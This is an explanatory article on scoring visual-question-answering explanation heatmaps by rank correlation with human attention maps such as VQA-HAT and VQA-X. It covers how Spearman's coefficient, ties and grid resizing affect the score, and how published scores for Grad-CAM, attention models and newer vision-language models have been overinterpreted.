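# Comparing explanation heatmaps with human attention by rank correlation: what the score shows and where it misleads

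## Visual questions, heatmaps and human attention maps

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. To find out which parts of the image a VQA model relied on, a researcher can draw a heatmap, a grid of numbers over the image with high values at the places that mattered to the model's output. Researchers often judge the heatmap by comparing it with a human map, which records the regions that people uncovered, looked at or marked for the same question. The usual score is a rank correlation, which compares the order in which the two maps rank places in the image and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) compared VQA models with people this way. *GLIMPSE* (2025) still uses the same human maps and a rank correlation to judge heatmaps for Qwen-VL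 2.5, a model that takes in images and text together.

### Right answers from the wrong evidence

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set up the task in the form that much later work builds on. They took 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and had online workers write three questions about each. They told the workers that a smart robot could already name every object in the scene, and asked for questions that would stump it but that a person looking at the picture could answer easily. Ten other workers then answered each question, and a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave it. The questions about one photograph included "What color are her eyes?" and "What is the mustache made of?", which concern the same face but are answered by looking at different parts of it.

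A model can get many such questions right without using the picture, because the wording often predicts the answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions in this dataset that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Workers wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about things it contained, such as a clock tower. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" therefore gives 87% accuracy.

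Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find, for each question about a picture, a similar picture with a different answer. Workers tended to give up on questions such as "What color is the banana?", because the answer is almost always yellow. A model that has learned to associate the word "banana" with "yellow" will therefore nearly always be right, and its answer does not show whether it used the banana in the picture.

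In their tests, a model given only the question scored 48.21% on the original dataset, while the strongest model with access to the image scored 60.36%. When the same models were tested without retraining on a version balanced with the new pictures, their scores fell to 41.40% and 54.22%.

Current models still do well on some benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, withheld the visual input from six widely used benchmarks, and four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports 49–60% accuracy on multiple-choice items without the image and 57–94% with it. The result depends heavily on the questions, though. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, drew 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks. On the original questions, six smaller open models dropped from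 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it.

Singla and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not separate a model that got the answer from the image from one that got it from the wording of the question. Withholding the image shows whether a model can answer without it, but not which part of the image the model uses when it has one, which is what researchers want from a heatmap. There is some reason to think the location matters. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports tests on eleven open models with images that contradicted the models' expectations. Degrading the contradicting object could switch a model between an answer based on the image and one based on expectation, whereas degrading an equal area elsewhere did not.

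### Attention weights

Some models produce a heatmap, called an attention map, while computing an answer. It consists of the weights that the model places on image locations. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the models that Das and colleagues later tested.

The model resizes the image to 448×448 pixels and passes it through a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the image in layer after layer. What comes out is a 14×14 grid. Each of its 196 cells covers a 32×32-pixel square of the image and holds 512 numbers that describe what the network found there. Another network turns the question into a single vector, $v_Q$. The model converts each cell's numbers into a vector $v_i$ of the same length as $v_Q$, combines it with the question, and computes one score per cell. A softmax function then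 turns the 196 scores into positive weights $p_i$ that sum to 1, and the model uses these to mix the regions:

$$\tilde{v} = \sum_{i} p_i v_i, \qquad u = \tilde{v} + v_Q$$

The weights $p_i$, laid out on their 14×14 grid, form the attention map. The two-layer version repeats the step with $u$ in place of $v_Q$ before a final layer predicts the answer. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle". The first layer puts weight on the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it, and the second concentrates the weight on the dogs.

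Training rewarded only right answers and did not specify where the model should put its weights. Das and colleagues call attention in such models "simply an intermediate variable" and consider it fortuitous that some of the maps make sense to a person. In the second equation above, the question vector also enters $u$ directly, without passing through the weights. A model of this kind could therefore put nearly all its weight on the banana in the image and still get "yellow" from the word "banana" in the question.

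### Grad-CAM

Many networks have no attention weights to show as a heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds a heatmap for any trained model that contains a convolutional network, without changing or retraining the model.

It works on feature maps. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of them, and each one (a "channel") is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Write $A^k$ for channel $k$, and $y^c$ for the score that the model gives to answer $c$ before it converts its scores into probabilities. The method first computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every channel, that is, how much the answer's score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Call this gradient $g_{ij}^k$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$. It then averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each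 channel, which leaves one weight per channel:

$$g_{ij}^k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^k$$

A large positive $\alpha_k^c$ means that more of pattern $k$ would raise the score of answer $c$. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the function ReLU does this last part):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

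In an invented example, two channels cover a 2×2 grid. Channel 1 has the values 4, 0, 2, 0 and weight 0.5. Channel 2 has the values 0, 4, 8, 0 and weight −0.25. Their weighted sum is 2, −1, −1, 0. The last step sets negative values to 0, so the heatmap is 2, 0, 0, 0. The last three cells are now tied, although their weighted sums were not all equal.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they want only the features that support the chosen answer, and cells with negative sums probably belong to other answers. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target and located objects less well.

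Since $c$ can be any answer, the method gives a different heatmap for each. For one VQA model, given the question "What color is the firehydrant?" and a hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, the heatmap centred on the lower red part for the answer "red", on the cap for "yellow", and on the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". The attention weights of Yang and colleagues are the same for every answer, because the model computes them before it chooses one.

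In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on heatmaps of this family, most of which differ in how they obtain the channel weights. They caution that a gradient measures local sensitivity, the response to a small change, which may not equal what a feature contributed.

The map is also coarse. Its grid is the same size as that of the feature maps used to compute it, and convolutional networks shrink their grids as they go deeper. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 7×7 and 14×14 as typical sizes at the last convolutional layer for a 224×224-pixel image, so each cell covers a square 32 or 16 pixels on a side. The smooth blobs in published figures come from stretching this grid over the photograph, which adds no detail. Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56×56,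 but they respond to edges and textures and tend to give noisy maps. Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between information about what is in the image and information about where it is.

Newer models often replace convolution with transformers, which divide the image into patches and pass information between them. The patches take the place of the feature-map grid, but the resulting grid is still fairly coarse. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 28×28 attention maps from the Molmo model and 13×13 maps from Qwen3.5.

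### How people made the reference maps

Human attention maps for this comparison usually come from one of two datasets. Das and colleagues made one of them, VQA-HAT (for "Human ATtention"), with a deblurring game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer, and rubbed the mouse over parts of the photograph to sharpen them. Repeated strokes sharpened a region further. Workers were told to sharpen as few regions as possible while still allowing someone else to answer the question from the result. The map records where the worker sharpened.

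Das and colleagues chose this design after trying two others. In one, workers did not see the answer and tended to stop too early. For example, when asked how many players were visible, a worker might uncover two, answer "2" and never find the third. In the other, workers saw both the answer and the sharp original, and had to imagine what somebody without the original would need, which proved awkward. To compare the designs, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened pictures to new workers, who answered 78.7% of the questions correctly with pictures from the chosen design, 75.2% with pictures from the design that hid the answer, and 71.2% with pictures from the design that showed the original. With fully sharp photographs the figure was 80.0%, so the chosen maps kept nearly everything that people needed.

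About 800 people contributed to the finished dataset, which covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation pair, which lets them measure how well people agree with one another.

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) designed VQA-X for a different purpose, to show what justifies an answer. They noted that people can look at much that doesn't justify the answer. Somebody looking for the name of a restaurant, for example, may glance at other buildings first. They therefore showed three annotators per item the whole, sharp image with the question and answer, and had them outline the objects or regions that most prominently justified the answer.

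VQA-X is mostly text. It has 41,817 written justifications for 32,886 question-answer pairs, but outlines for only a sample, with 3,000 annotations for validation and 3,000 for testing. The questions also differ. Park and colleagues preferred questions that, by an earlier estimate, a person must be at least nine years old to answer, and added questions that have different answers for two similar images. They wanted to go beyond questions like the colour of a banana, where there is little to explain.

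A VQA-HAT map therefore shows what somebody uncovered while working towards a known answer, and a VQA-X map shows what somebody who could see the whole picture marked as the reason for that answer. In the few examples that Park and colleagues set side by side, the VQA-X outlines follow the objects closely, while the areas sharpened in VQA-HAT spill over onto irrelevant objects. Neither dataset includes eye-tracking data. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (Araújo, Maia and Pedrini, 2025) describes a smaller dataset that does, AiR, with 20 participants, 987 images and 1,422 questions. The workers for both VQA-HAT and VQA-X saw the correct answer, so their maps show the evidence for that answer, whereas a heatmap may come from a model that gave a wrong one.

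### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers too often conflate two qualities of a good explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. For a heatmap, this means how far it agrees with what people consider the right evidence. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, similarly define plausibility in VQA as the alignment between explanations of which features matter to the model and explanations of which features matter to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output.

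Domeniconi and colleagues describe a hypothetical network trained to detect tumours in X-rays. Every training image with a tumour happens to have a small cross at the bottom, so the network learns to rely on the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is faithful to the network, but a user will call it bad because the cross is nowhere near the tumour. If doctors' outlines of the tumour served as the human map, this heatmap would score badly, while one that highlighted the tumour would score well despite misrepresenting the network.

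In a similar real case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network scored 82% at test time. Grad-CAM heatmaps were useful because they showed that it was relying on the wrong evidence, namely faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, the network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

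A rank correlation with a human map measures plausibility, as Ying and colleagues define it. The score is harder to interpret as evidence about the model. Selvaraju and colleagues report a correlation of 0.136 between Grad-CAM heatmaps for one VQA model and the VQA-HAT maps, where random maps score zero, and they take it as a sign that the model is surprisingly good at finding the right regions. But 0.136 is low, and the same score could result if the model mostly used other evidence, if it used the right evidence but Grad-CAM showed it poorly, or if the human maps contain a good deal besides the evidence.

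## How the score is computed

Selvaraju and colleagues report a score of 0.136 for Grad-CAM. This score summarises many comparisons, each between one heatmap and a human map for the same question. Das and colleagues set out the procedure in 2016. Later papers cite it but sometimes change one or more of its steps.

### From two maps to one number

Das and colleagues scale the heatmap and the human map to 14×14, rank the 196 cells of each map by value, and compute the correlation between the two lists of ranks. They then average the correlations over all image-question pairs in the VQA-HAT validation set.

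Scaling to 14×14 cells changes the human map more than it changes some of the heatmaps. The attention maps of Yang and colleagues are already that size, but a human map records mouse strokes on the photograph itself. If the photograph is 640×480 pixels, each cell covers about 46×34 pixels, and whatever a worker sharpened or left blurred in that area becomes a single value.

The reason for using ranks lies in the softmax function. In its general form, the weights depend on a "temperature" $T$ as well as on the raw scores $a_i$:

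$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the weight on a few cells and a high one spreads it out, but the ranking of the cells by weight stays the same. Das and colleagues wanted a score that changes in temperature could not affect. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) give the same reason for preferring rank correlation to Pearson's correlation, which is computed on the values themselves.

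This protection covers only maps that are not resized before ranking. Suppose resizing averages pixels in pairs, and one pair has the weights 0.40 and 0.02 while another has 0.25 and 0.25. The second pair has the higher average. Halving the temperature squares the weights (apart from a common factor), which gives the first pair the higher average and reverses their ranking.

Ranks also discard information about how concentrated a map is. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* reports results for four image-captioning models. The two with the highest rank correlation with human attention spread their own attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of about 195 of 196 patches, while people concentrated theirs on roughly 18 to 26.

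### Spearman's coefficient

Let $r_i$ be the rank of cell $i$ in the heatmap and $s_i$ its rank in the human map, with $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ the mean ranks. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

When no two cells in a map are tied, its ranks are simply the numbers 1 to $n$ in some order. Both sums under the square roots then equal $n(n^2-1)/12$, whatever the maps look like. With $d_i = r_i - s_i$, the formula reduces to

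$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For a 14×14 grid the denominator is 7,529,340. An invented 3×3 grid is easier to follow. Rank 1 goes to the highest value.

| Cell | Heatmap | Human map | Heatmap rank | Human rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.06 | 0.02 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Top centre | 0.12 | 0.10 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
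| Middle left | 0.25 | 0.08 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Centre | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle right | 0.09 | 0.20 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 0.07 | 0.01 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| Bottom centre | 0.05 | 0.11 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Bottom right | 0.02 | 0.03 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 58, and $n(n^2-1)$ is 9 × 80 = 720, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 58}{720} \approx 0.517$$

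The longer formula gives 31/60, which is the same number.

Dividing the heatmap's temperature by four would raise the weight of its centre cell from 0.30 to 0.66. Pearson's correlation between the two maps would rise from 0.71 to 0.80, but Spearman's coefficient would stay at 0.517.

The bottom-left cell has little weight in either map (0.07 and 0.01), yet it contributes 16 of the 58 points of disagreement. Ranking counts the order of the unimportant cells as much as the order of the important ones, and most cells in a 196-cell grid are usually unimportant.

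The score correlates the rank of each cell, as in the table. Some sorting functions instead return a list of cell numbers, which can be ordered from the highest-valued cell to the lowest. Correlating those lists for the two maps gives the wrong score, 0.35 if the cells are numbered row by row.

### Ties

Human maps contain many ties, because every area a worker never touched has the same value. If a worker sharpens a quarter of the picture, about 147 of the 196 cells tie for the lowest value. Das and colleagues break these ties by adding random noise of the order of $10^{-14}$ to the human maps, which puts tied cells in a random order but is far too small to reorder cells that differ. They repeat the calculation three times with fresh noise and average the results.

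A more common convention in statistics gives tied cells the average of the ranks they occupy, which can change the score. Suppose the four lowest cells of the human map above were all 0, so that they shared ranks 6 to 9. Depending on how the noise ordered them, the score would fall between 0.50 and 0.73, with an average of 0.617. With average ranks (7.5 for each tied cell), the longer formula gives 0.644. The short formula gives 0.658, which is wrong because that formula relies on the ranks varying as much as the numbers 1 to 9, and tied ranks vary less.

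The extreme case is a completely uniform map, in which all values are tied. With average ranks, the longer formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero, while the short one always gives 0.5 if the other map has no ties. *U-CAM* (Patro, Lunayach and colleagues, 2019) lists its scoring procedure line by line and uses the short formula, but gives no rule for ties.

The noise must be large enough that rounding doesn't remove it. Noise of $10^{-14}$ is large enough in double precision, where numbers just above 1 are about $2\times10^{-16}$ apart. In single precision the spacing is about $10^{-7}$, so the same noise would break ties among cells at exactly 0 but would be lost to rounding in cells with values near 1, which would remain tied.

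Das and colleagues describe adding noise to break ties only in the human maps. That was probably enough for the attention maps they tested, since softmax weights are rarely exactly equal. But Grad-CAM's final ReLU can leave much of its heatmap tied at zero too, and they state no rule for ties in the model's heatmap.

### The journal version and released code

The preprint and the 2016 conference version describe the same steps and the same treatment of ties. Das and colleagues published a longer version in the journal *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2017. In its abstract, they again compare the maps by rank-order correlation and mention no change to the method. They added an experiment in which they trained VQA models to match the human maps and found that this improved the models' performance.

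Released code is of limited help. The instructions for Park and colleagues' code cover training the model and saving its attention maps, but not scoring them. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* comes with its analysis code and human heatmaps, but its procedure differs considerably from the 2016 procedure.

### What later papers changed

*Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) was among the first papers to apply the score to a model without attention weights. The table compares its procedure with the original and three later ones.

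| Work | Grid | Human maps | Treatment of the heatmap before ranking | Ties | Several people's maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 14×14 | Sharpened areas (VQA-HAT) | Scaling | Noise on the human map, three trials | Not stated |
| Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues | 14×14 | VQA-HAT | Absolute values, scaling, normalisation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Park and colleagues | 14×14 | Outlined regions (VQA-X); also VQA-HAT | Scaling | Not stated | Not stated |
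| Ray and colleagues | 7×7 | VQA-HAT | Flattening into a list of 49 values | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* | 256×256 | Eye fixations | Bilinear enlargement, normalisation | Not stated | One score per participant |

**Absolute values.** For occlusion, one of their two methods, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues divided the image into a 16×16 grid, covered one cell at a time with a grey patch, and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. The recorded value is negative when covering a cell makes the answer more probable. Taking absolute values moves such a cell from the bottom of the ranking to near the top if the effect was large. The heatmap then shows influence on the answer in either direction, whereas Grad-CAM keeps only the evidence in favour. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues present this step as following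 the protocol of Das and colleagues, who didn't need it because softmax weights are always positive. The normalisation doesn't change the ranking if it only divides each map by its total.

**Outlined regions.** A single VQA-X annotation is an outline, so before scaling it has only two values, one inside and one outside. Shrinking it produces some intermediate values along the edges but leaves large blocks of ties elsewhere. Park and colleagues follow Das and colleagues in computing the score and do not mention ties. For a uniform baseline map, they report scores of +0.0003 on VQA-X and −0.0007 on VQA-HAT. If they had given tied cells their average rank, the longer formula would have produced no value for this map, and the short one would have produced a value far from zero. Most likely, therefore, they too put tied cells in a random order.

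Ray and colleagues use a coarser grid. Their model encodes the image as 7×7 cells, each covering the area of four cells in the original procedure, and they compute Spearman's coefficient on the 49 attention values. They call the result the "relevance" of an explanation and use it to study when people expect a model to be right. They do not describe how they reduced the human maps to this size.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* compares maps on a finer grid. It studies image captioning instead of VQA, and its human maps come from an eye tracker. The researchers made a separate 256×256 map for each participant by blurring the gaze points and weighting them by how long the person looked. They enlarged the models' 14×14 attention maps to the same size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. The correlation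 is therefore computed over 65,536 pixels, although each model map originally had only 196 values.

The score is an average of rank correlations, one for each participant and image. The correlations are averaged first across each participant's images and then across participants. Before the first average, each correlation is converted with Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. The mean is converted back afterwards. For example, correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.57 this way, compared with a plain mean of 0.50.

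Other papers blur or merge the human maps first. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) uses maps from ClickMe, an online game unrelated to VQA. It smooths them with a 49×49 kernel to reduce noise from the game's interface, then correlates two players' maps. It reports a model's score as a fraction of the average correlation between players. *GLIMPSE* uses only open-ended questions with at least three human maps and averages each question's maps into one before computing the correlation.

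### What papers leave out

Readers often cannot tell which version of the procedure produced a published number. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018) scores models on both VQA-HAT and VQA-X and refers to the earlier papers for the method. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports VQA-HAT results and defines rank correlation in general terms, but gives no grid size or rule for ties.

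Even the original description omits the interpolation method. To shrink a human map, a program can average all the pixels under each cell or sample one or a few near the cell's centre. With cells about 40 pixels wide, sampling can miss a thin mouse stroke entirely. Occlusion maps also need interpolation, because a 16×16 grid does not divide evenly into 14×14 and each new cell has to combine several old ones.

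It is also unclear how most papers handle the three human maps that VQA-HAT provides for each validation question. They could compare the heatmap with each map and average the scores, merge the maps first, or use only one. Das and colleagues do not specify which they did, but the uncertainty they report for random maps narrows it down a little. The correlation between a random ordering of 196 cells and any fixed, untied ordering has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{195}$, or about 0.072. Averaging over 1,374 independent comparisons gives a standard error of 0.0019, and averaging over three times as many gives 0.0011. They report 0.001, which fits the larger number of comparisons. But they also ran three trials for each comparison, so the factor of three could come from the trials instead of the human maps.

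Ray and colleagues may also have counted each person's map as a separate item. They report 3,120 image-question pairs for testing and 1,000 for validation, a total of 4,120, and the VQA-HAT validation set contains 4,122 individual human maps (1,374 × 3).

The choice between individual and averaged human maps also affects the human ceiling, which is the score of one person's map against another's. Das and colleagues computed it from individual maps. Averaging three maps removes some of the differences between individuals, so when a heatmap is scored against an average map, as in *GLIMPSE*, the ceiling should be computed against averages too.

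## The case that agreement shows a model looks in the right place

Some researchers treat a high score as evidence that the model gets its answers from the right part of the image. Zhang, Niebles and Soto write in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* that a "high rank-correlation means that the model is 'looking at' image areas" that match those a person used to answer the same question.

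### The argument

The argument starts from a test by Das and colleagues, in which new workers answered almost as accurately from the partly sharpened pictures as from fully sharp ones. The sharpened regions, together with a blurred view of the rest, therefore hold nearly all the evidence a person needs. If a model answers correctly and its heatmap ranks those same regions highest, it is probably using the evidence in them. A model that guessed from the wording of the question could still produce a heatmap that matched the human map by chance, but over 1,374 question-image pairs these chance correlations should average about zero.

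But averaging does not remove agreement that has a common cause. For example, if human maps and heatmaps both highlight the middle of the picture, they will agree on every question whether or not the model uses the evidence there.

Two recent papers support the inference from "this region contains the evidence" to "the model uses it". *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) uses GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, to examine models that process both images and text. Within a series of related models, those that put more attention on the region relevant to the answer were more accurate. In a test on 100 random examples, weakening a model's attention to that region clearly lowered its accuracy. The study did not take these regions from human attention maps.

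*GLIMPSE* uses the VQA-HAT maps and tests the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL 2.5. Its deletion test removes image patches from highest to lowest on a given map and tracks the model's confidence in its original response, scaled so that the intact image scores 1 and a fully blurred one scores 0. Over the first 30% of patches, confidence averaged 0.589 with the human maps, 0.617 with the best heatmap, and between 0.719 and 0.901 with the other five. Removing the regions people had sharpened therefore lowered the model's confidence most. The human maps also did better than the best heatmap in an insertion test, which restores patches to a blurred image (0.502 against 0.424).

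This is probably the best evidence for the argument, since it shows that the regions people chose also matter to the model. But the comparison does not include removing patches in random order or from the centre outwards, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on the particular regions people picked for each question.

The score is also easy to compute. Das and colleagues have already collected the human maps, so scoring a new heatmap only requires ranking 196 cells, whereas a deletion test requires running the model again after each removal. The result is a single number with a small standard error, which researchers can compare with published scores for other models.

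Even in this form, the argument works better for high scores than for low ones. The workers' test shows that the sharpened regions are sufficient for answering, but not that they are necessary. Das and colleagues note that for the question "What animal is present in the picture?", a region containing the cat is sufficient, and so is any larger region around it. They consider the smallest necessary region ill-defined, because people could probably still answer with random pixels blacked out.

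A model can use good evidence that people did not mark. *GLIMPSE* gives the example of a tennis photograph with the question "What type of court is this?" People concentrated on the player, while the model's heatmap highlighted the orange surface and the court lines. The rank correlation was negative, but the model correctly answered that it was a clay court, and the surface is arguably better evidence for that than the player.

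### The original scores

Das and colleagues compared the human maps with attention maps from two VQA models, SAN-2 and HieCoAtt. SAN-2 is the two-layer model of Yang and colleagues. HieCoAtt is the hierarchical co-attention network that led the public VQA Challenge at the time. It produces separate attention maps from the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. The table gives the mean rank correlations on the VQA-HAT validation set.

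| Map compared with the human maps | Mean rank correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SAN-2 | 0.249 | 0.004 |
| HieCoAtt, word level | 0.246 | 0.004 |
| HieCoAtt, phrase level | 0.256 | 0.004 |
| HieCoAtt, question level | 0.264 | 0.004 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Judd saliency | 0.497 | 0.004 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | 0.003 |

The Judd saliency maps come from a model trained to predict where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds, and the model isn't given the question.

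Das and colleagues conclude that the attention models of the time "do not seem to be 'looking' at the same regions as humans". They also conclude that models seem to agree slightly more with people as they become more accurate (accuracy was 58.9% for SAN and 62.1% for HieCoAtt).

The gap between models and people supports the first conclusion, since the best attention map reaches 42% of the human score. But a positive score alone does not show that a model looks in the right place for the question. The Judd model scores 0.497, well above the best attention map's 0.264, without being given a question. Das and colleagues attribute its high score to centre bias, the tendency of human maps to concentrate near the middle of the image.

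The second conclusion rests on two models. The question-level map of HieCoAtt, the more accurate model, scores 0.015 higher than SAN-2, but HieCoAtt's three maps differ by up to 0.018, and its word-level map scores slightly below SAN-2. The choice of map therefore affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. Das and colleagues qualified their conclusion with "slightly" and said that their dataset would allow a more thorough check as new models appeared. Araújo and colleagues, later describing VQA-HAT in their 2025 paper on generating artificial datasets, state without qualification that the correlation increases as attention-based models become more accurate.

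### Scores for explanation methods

Das and colleagues scored attention weights, which the model uses to compute its answer. Other researchers soon applied the score to heatmaps computed afterwards for models without attention weights. For these models, the argument also depends on the heatmap being a good account of what the model used.

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues tested two such methods, occlusion and guided backpropagation, on a model that combines a convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question. Occlusion hides one patch of the image at a time. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network layer by layer to compute how much a small change in each pixel would alter the probability of the predicted answer. At each ReLU, it discards negative gradients, which gives sharper maps.

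Guided backpropagation scored 0.292 and occlusion 0.173, each with a standard error of 0.004. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues describe both as "weakly positively correlated" with the human maps and far from the agreement between people. They conclude that VQA models without attention mechanisms "may be implicitly attending to relevant regions", which is a fair reading because of the "may". Their table lists the random and human scores from Das and colleagues but leaves out the Judd score, which is higher than the scores for both guided backpropagation and occlusion.

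Selvaraju and colleagues report a Grad-CAM score of 0.136 on the same 1,374 validation pairs. They compare it only with random maps, and conclude that even models without attention are "surprisingly good at localizing discriminative regions". The score is clearly above chance, but with so many pairs, even a very weak correlation could be. If the standard error were again about 0.004, a mean of 0.01 would pass an ordinary significance test. The score does not support "surprisingly good", since people score 0.623 and a map that ignores the question scores 0.497.

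Both papers cite the same released VQA model, so one model has scores of 0.136, 0.173 and 0.292 on the same human maps. The range is about ten times the difference between the scores of SAN-2 and the question-level map of HieCoAtt. Some of it may come from differences in procedure, such as Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues taking absolute values before ranking, but most of it probably comes from the heatmap methods. If so, scores are comparable across models only when the heatmap method stays the same, and even then the method may suit one model better than another.

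It is not obvious which of the three scores to believe. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference for faithfulness because it directly measures the effect of hiding each patch. By that reasoning, the occlusion score of 0.173 is the best available estimate for this model, and the guided backpropagation score overstates how closely the model matches human attention.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger claim. The paper introduced ALBEF, a transformer model pretrained on millions of images paired with text. Li and colleagues computed Grad-CAM heatmaps on the same 1,374 pairs, reported "a high correlation of 0.205", and concluded that ALBEF "looks at appropriate regions when making decisions". The main text calls the heatmaps "highly correlated with where humans would look".

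By the standards of the original table, 0.205 isn't high. It is below all four attention maps from 2016, and it is about a third of the human score. Three details of the set-up also weaken the conclusion:

- Li and colleagues computed the heatmaps for the correct answer, not for the answer the model gave. Where the model was wrong, the heatmap shows what would have supported the right answer, which says little about how the model made its decision.
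- They took the heatmaps from the third cross-attention layer, which they describe as specialised in grounding, that is, in linking words to places in the image. It had located objects best on another dataset. Other layers might well have scored lower.
- Their VQA training used the validation set as well as the training set. If the model they analysed was trained this way, it may have learned from some of the questions on which they compared it with people.

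The size of these numbers is easier to judge as a share of correctly ordered pairs. Suppose one picks two cells at random and asks whether the heatmap and the human map agree on which is higher. If the values in the two maps followed a joint normal distribution, a Spearman coefficient of $\rho$ would correspond to agreement on a share

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

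of pairs. Real human maps are not normally distributed and contain many ties, so the last column below is only a rough guide.

| Map | Score | Share of the human score | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0% | 50% |
| Grad-CAM, model without attention | 0.136 | 22% | 55% |
| Occlusion, model without attention | 0.173 | 28% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM, ALBEF | 0.205 | 33% | 57% |
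| HieCoAtt, question level | 0.264 | 42% | 59% |
| Guided backpropagation, model without attention | 0.292 | 47% | 60% |
| Judd saliency | 0.497 | 80% | 67% |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | 100% | 72% |

On this conversion, the Grad-CAM heatmaps that Selvaraju and colleagues found surprisingly good would put about 55 pairs in 100 in the same order as the human maps, compared with 50 by chance. Human maps would agree with one another on only about 72, so the range between chance and human agreement is fairly narrow.

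### Scores for current models

*GLIMPSE* applies the same reasoning to Qwen, a much larger model that answers in full sentences. The paper's introduction cites studies in which models tend to be more accurate if they align with human attention or are trained to do so, as in HINT. Its method multiplies Qwen's attention weights by their positive gradients for each piece of text the model generates. It then combines the layers, giving later ones more weight, and merges the results into one heatmap for the whole response.

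The paper reports normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) alongside the rank correlation. NSS rescales the heatmap to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values over the places where the human map is highest, here the top 5%. A random map should score about 0, and a score of 1 means that the heatmap averages one standard deviation above its overall mean at those places.

| Heatmap for Qwen-VL 2.5 (32B) | Rank correlation | NSS |
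|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, averaged over layers | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 |
| TMME, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 |
| *GLIMPSE* | 0.250 | 1.014 |

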